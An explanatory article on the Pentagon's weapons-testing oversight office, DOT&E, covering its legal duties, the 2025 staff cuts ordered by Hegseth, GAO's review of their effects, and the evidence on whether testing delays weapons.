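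The live-fire law grew out of a later dispute over what would happen when an enemy hit a Bradley. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire Soviet anti-tank weapons at vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred smaller, controlled shots, which would improve the data behind its computer models. It considered many of Burton's shots wasteful because it already knew they would go through the armour. Burton thought the smaller tests were unrealistic and would hide the danger to the crew. The two sides disagreed about how well a model built from tests of parts can predict what happens to the whole, a question that is still disputed for unfamiliar designs.

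Burton's tests forced the Army to improve the Bradley's armour and fire protection, according to *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns for stricter testing. Congress passed a law requiring realistic live-fire tests in 1986 and gave DOT&E oversight of them in 1994.

### What the law requires and what officials can skip

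A major program can't go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has approved the operational test plan, typical users have carried out the test, and its director has reported the results to the defense secretary and Congress. But the director can't veto a weapon. Officials may approve full production after a bad report, and they may send a weapon to the troops before the test is over, in which case the director has to report on it early. The law therefore limits how many copies the Pentagon buys more than how soon troops get the first ones. The Army, for example, put its Dark Eagle missile into service before DOT&E had enough data to judge it.

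The defense secretary can waive full live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The secretary must normally do this before full-scale development begins, and must also explain how the program will assess the weapon instead. In wartime, the president can suspend the live-fire requirement.

Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director can also take concerns straight to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval.

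These duties apply to major programs. DOT&E oversees other programs only if its director puts them on a list. This includes programs in the middle tier of acquisition, the fast track used for the F-15EX fighter and the HACM missile. As the Pentagon moves more work to the fast track, DOT&E automatically oversees less of it.

### Hegseth's order and the case for it

Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in a memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He gave the department seven days to end all contractor support, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. According to press reports, the order cut the office from 94 people to 46, counting one senior executive in addition to the 30 civilians. Before the order, 82 of the 94 were civilians, according to Military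 Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office also lost between 100 and 200 contract staff.

Hegseth argued that the office had grown beyond what the law requires. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the department to get the best weapons to troops quickly. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which run the tests and write the first evaluations. If a second office reviews the plans, asks for changes and analyses the results again, a program may have to wait and pay for work its own service has largely done. The Pentagon said the cuts would return DOT&E to the role Congress intended and show more trust in the services and field commanders.

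He made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced new rules for buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times (2026). While testers look for faults in a new weapon, troops have to fight and train with the old one, which may be more dangerous. The crash of a worn-out T-38 this May shows that waiting for a replacement can also be unsafe.

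Some people outside the administration agree with parts of this. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E adds value but is "burdensome", and that scaling back its expanded role might make sense. A former senior defence official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do so much of their own testing. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards.

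### The critics

Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". He conceded that the office did many things the law does not specify, such as promoting new test methods, but said the services lack the people to take over that work. He counted about 250 skilled testers, including contractors, among those affected.

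William LaPlante, the former acquisition chief who described how a hastily tested weapon had failed in Ukraine, stressed that testers should be independent, because the people who build a weapon or manage its program have reasons to make a test easy. He said the Air Force's own test centre may find a problem but lack the power to get it fixed. DOT&E has had more influence because the press and Congress read its reports. LaPlante also expected the need for specialist testers to grow as weapons use more AI and complex software.

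Some critics suspect that the cuts were motivated by Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump wants. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites sources who said DOT&E's plan to oversee the shield's testing was at least part of the reason for the cuts. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said. Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome, and the claim rests on unnamed sources and inference.

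### GAO's review after a year

GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, so the cut to 30 went deeper than the first reports suggested. Only 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office later regained some posts. The table uses data that GAO published in June 2026.

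| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The other 37 posts in May 2025 were presumably in directorates that the office closed. Space and cyber have recovered most of their posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of the posts it had.

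DOT&E also removed programs from its oversight list, which fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided oversight was no longer necessary for others. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, left the operational-test list, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The XM7 is the first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family.

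Although the list is shorter, each remaining post covers more programs. The office had about two programs per civilian post before the order (265 programs for 126 posts), nearly six just after it (173 for 30) and nearly four in January 2026 (173 for 45). These ratios understate the workload of the action officers, who assess individual programs, because the posts include managers and administrators. The ratios also leave out the lost contractors.

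Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare expertise. That loss matters because Russian jamming was the most likely reason that Excalibur shells missed in Ukraine after passing their tests in Arizona.

The end of contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, had managed the data for the office. Staff then had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programs. The office also lost its senior executive deputies, who had dealt with the services' acquisition officials at roughly the rank of a two-star general.

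In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some of the 110 may be too small or too early in development to need its attention. But action officers feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Much of GAO's evidence for the increased risk came from the office's staff, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back, but the figures for posts and programs don't depend on staff opinions.

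### Does oversight slow weapons down?

Hegseth based the order on the premise that DOT&E delayed weapons. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis supporting the order as of May 2026. The available studies predate the order by about ten years.

DOT&E's 2014 study of 115 late programs found that faults exposed by tests contributed to the delay in 87 (76%). Trouble running the tests contributed in 26 (23%), always alongside another cause. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, by the office's director, Gilmore, reported an earlier count of 67 programs that were late or far over budget. Faults found in testing affected 56 of them, and trouble running the tests affected eight. Only one program was late purely because of a test, which slipped by a year when the Army unit due to take part deployed.

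Problems with tests were most common in the Navy, where they affected 16 of 43 late programs in the 2014 study. The Navy often needed a ship, a crew and a realistic target at the same time, and one of them was unavailable. The cuts to the oversight office do not relieve that shortage.

According to DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost, It Pays* (2011), IDA produced an early version of the study. IDA worked for DOT&E under contract and shared its interest in clearing testing of blame. The Pentagon's acquisition chief had more reason to find fault with testers, because program managers had complained that testers added requirements, cost and time. Those complaints prompted the acquisition chief to commission a separate review in 2011. The review, which relied on interviews, found no significant evidence that testers typically did so.

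When testing finds a fault that delays a program, the DOT&E studies attribute the delay to the fault, even though the program would have stayed on schedule without the test. Hegseth could answer that troops would then have had the weapon sooner, though with its fault. That might be better if the fault is minor or the weapon being replaced is worse.

In a 2002 operational test, a new version of the Patriot air-defence missile did not meet all its main requirements, and the Army put off full-rate production, by at least 15 years according to the 2014 study. But the Army kept buying missiles and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. It performed well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. Counts based on production decisions can therefore overstate how long troops had to wait, since the test office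 recorded a 15-year delay for a weapon that troops had been using for almost all of that time.

The most independent study of DOT&E's oversight is GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), which Congress requested. GAO asked the armed services which programs had involved serious disputes with DOT&E, and they named 42 of the 454 that the office had overseen in five years. GAO examined ten of the worst cases and judged that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all of them. Only three of the ten involved large costs or delays.

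One of the three was about how much to trust a simulation. The Navy wanted to assess a destroyer's defences with limited missile shots, tests on land and computer models. DOT&E wanted missiles fired at an unmanned ship carrying the new radar and combat system, because the Navy's plan would not supply the data to validate its models. The unmanned ship would have added an estimated $320 million to $470 million to the cost, of which the Navy might have recovered about $230 million by reusing the equipment.

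Another dispute was over whether to set off explosives underwater near the carrier Ford to see what the shock would break. The Navy wanted to rely on tests of individual components and postpone the full trial to the next carrier. GAO reported that doing the trial on the Ford could delay its deployment by one to six months. The Navy ran the trial on the Ford in 2021, before the ship's first deployment.

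GAO's count covers only disputes, so it leaves out any delays from ordinary approvals. Officials complained about how long DOT&E took to sign test plans. The office approved 620 test documents and disapproved 14 from 2010 to 2014, but nobody seems to have measured how long those approvals took.

Even a short delay from DOT&E, such as a hypothetical six months added to every program, could matter more if AI speeds up the rest of the work.

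| Length of program | Length without the six months | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 11.5 years | 1.04 times |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 1.11 times |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.33 times |

Removing the office's share of the delay would barely shorten an ordinary program today, but it would save a large fraction of the time on a missile that AI had helped to develop in two years. The case for cutting oversight would then look much stronger than the old studies suggest. But an unfamiliar design is also more likely to contain a fault that only a realistic test can find. A better remedy might be for DOT&E to approve test plans faster, which would require more staff or better tools.

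Operational tests are cheap relative to the weapons. Gilmore put their average cost at 0.65% of a program's total, or $65 million for a $10 billion program. If fixing a serious fault after delivery would cost $1 billion, a $65 million test pays for itself when it has more than a 6.5% chance of catching the fault in time. In the 2014 study, operational tests found faults in 49 programs, at least 15% of the 320 then on the oversight list, though few of those faults would have cost $1 billion. This calculation also leaves out the cost of any delay.

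### Congress protects the office and loosens the rules

Hegseth's November 2025 reforms, called the Warfighting Acquisition System, put "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of buying weapons and made speed the "organizing principle". In December Congress passed a defence law that its authors called "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation", according to MeriTalk. One section of the law created an alternative test pathway for some software.

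The same law requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E's director to do the job. It also protects seven test activities, including one that assesses cyber defences, until the end of September 2027. The secretary, acting through the director, can still get around that protection by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. Lawmakers did not restore the lost posts, but they told DOT&E to assess testing of the command network for homeland missile defence, which will be central to Golden Dome.

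Congress still seems to be pursuing both aims in the drafts of the next defence bill, which committees completed in June 2026. The House version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, and the Senate version has one on an alternative test pathway.

The Pentagon can remove its own rules without waiting for Congress. In January 2026 it set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive AI testing requirements set by policy rather than law. It also wants to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the department lacks the staff and equipment to evaluate systems it adopts so quickly. They warn that operators will bypass a system they have learned not to trust,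 in which case quick approval gains little.

On 12 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the DOT&E cuts. In a letter that drew on GAO's review, they requested the analysis behind the order and the $300 million estimate. They also asked how the office would measure its performance if AI took over some of its duties. They requested answers by 26 August.

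### What is known of harm and time saved

GAO reported a greater risk of hidden faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. It published its review only 13 months after the order, too soon to conclude much from the lack of confirmed cases. Many of the affected weapons are still in development, and a fault may not appear until a unit goes to war.

No measurement shows that the cuts saved time either. The average time to deliver a weapon rose in GAO's latest assessment, though nearly all of that time passed before the cuts. GAO's main advice this year was to start programs only with mature technology, or to develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). GAO also found that some fast-track programs were delayed because they had started with immature technology,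 and less oversight would not have fixed that.

The claimed savings of $300 million a year are also hard to check. If the figure is right, six years of savings would equal the $1.8 billion the Army spent on its IVAS goggles.

By 31 July DOT&E had removed its annual reports from its public website. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon had scrapped them. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and Warren and her colleagues say Congress always meant the public to see it. POGO (2026) has archived the old reports, which supplied most of the public figures on the Ford's catapults and the F-35's simulator. The fiscal 2026 report, the first to cover a full year after the cuts, is due to Congress by the end of January.
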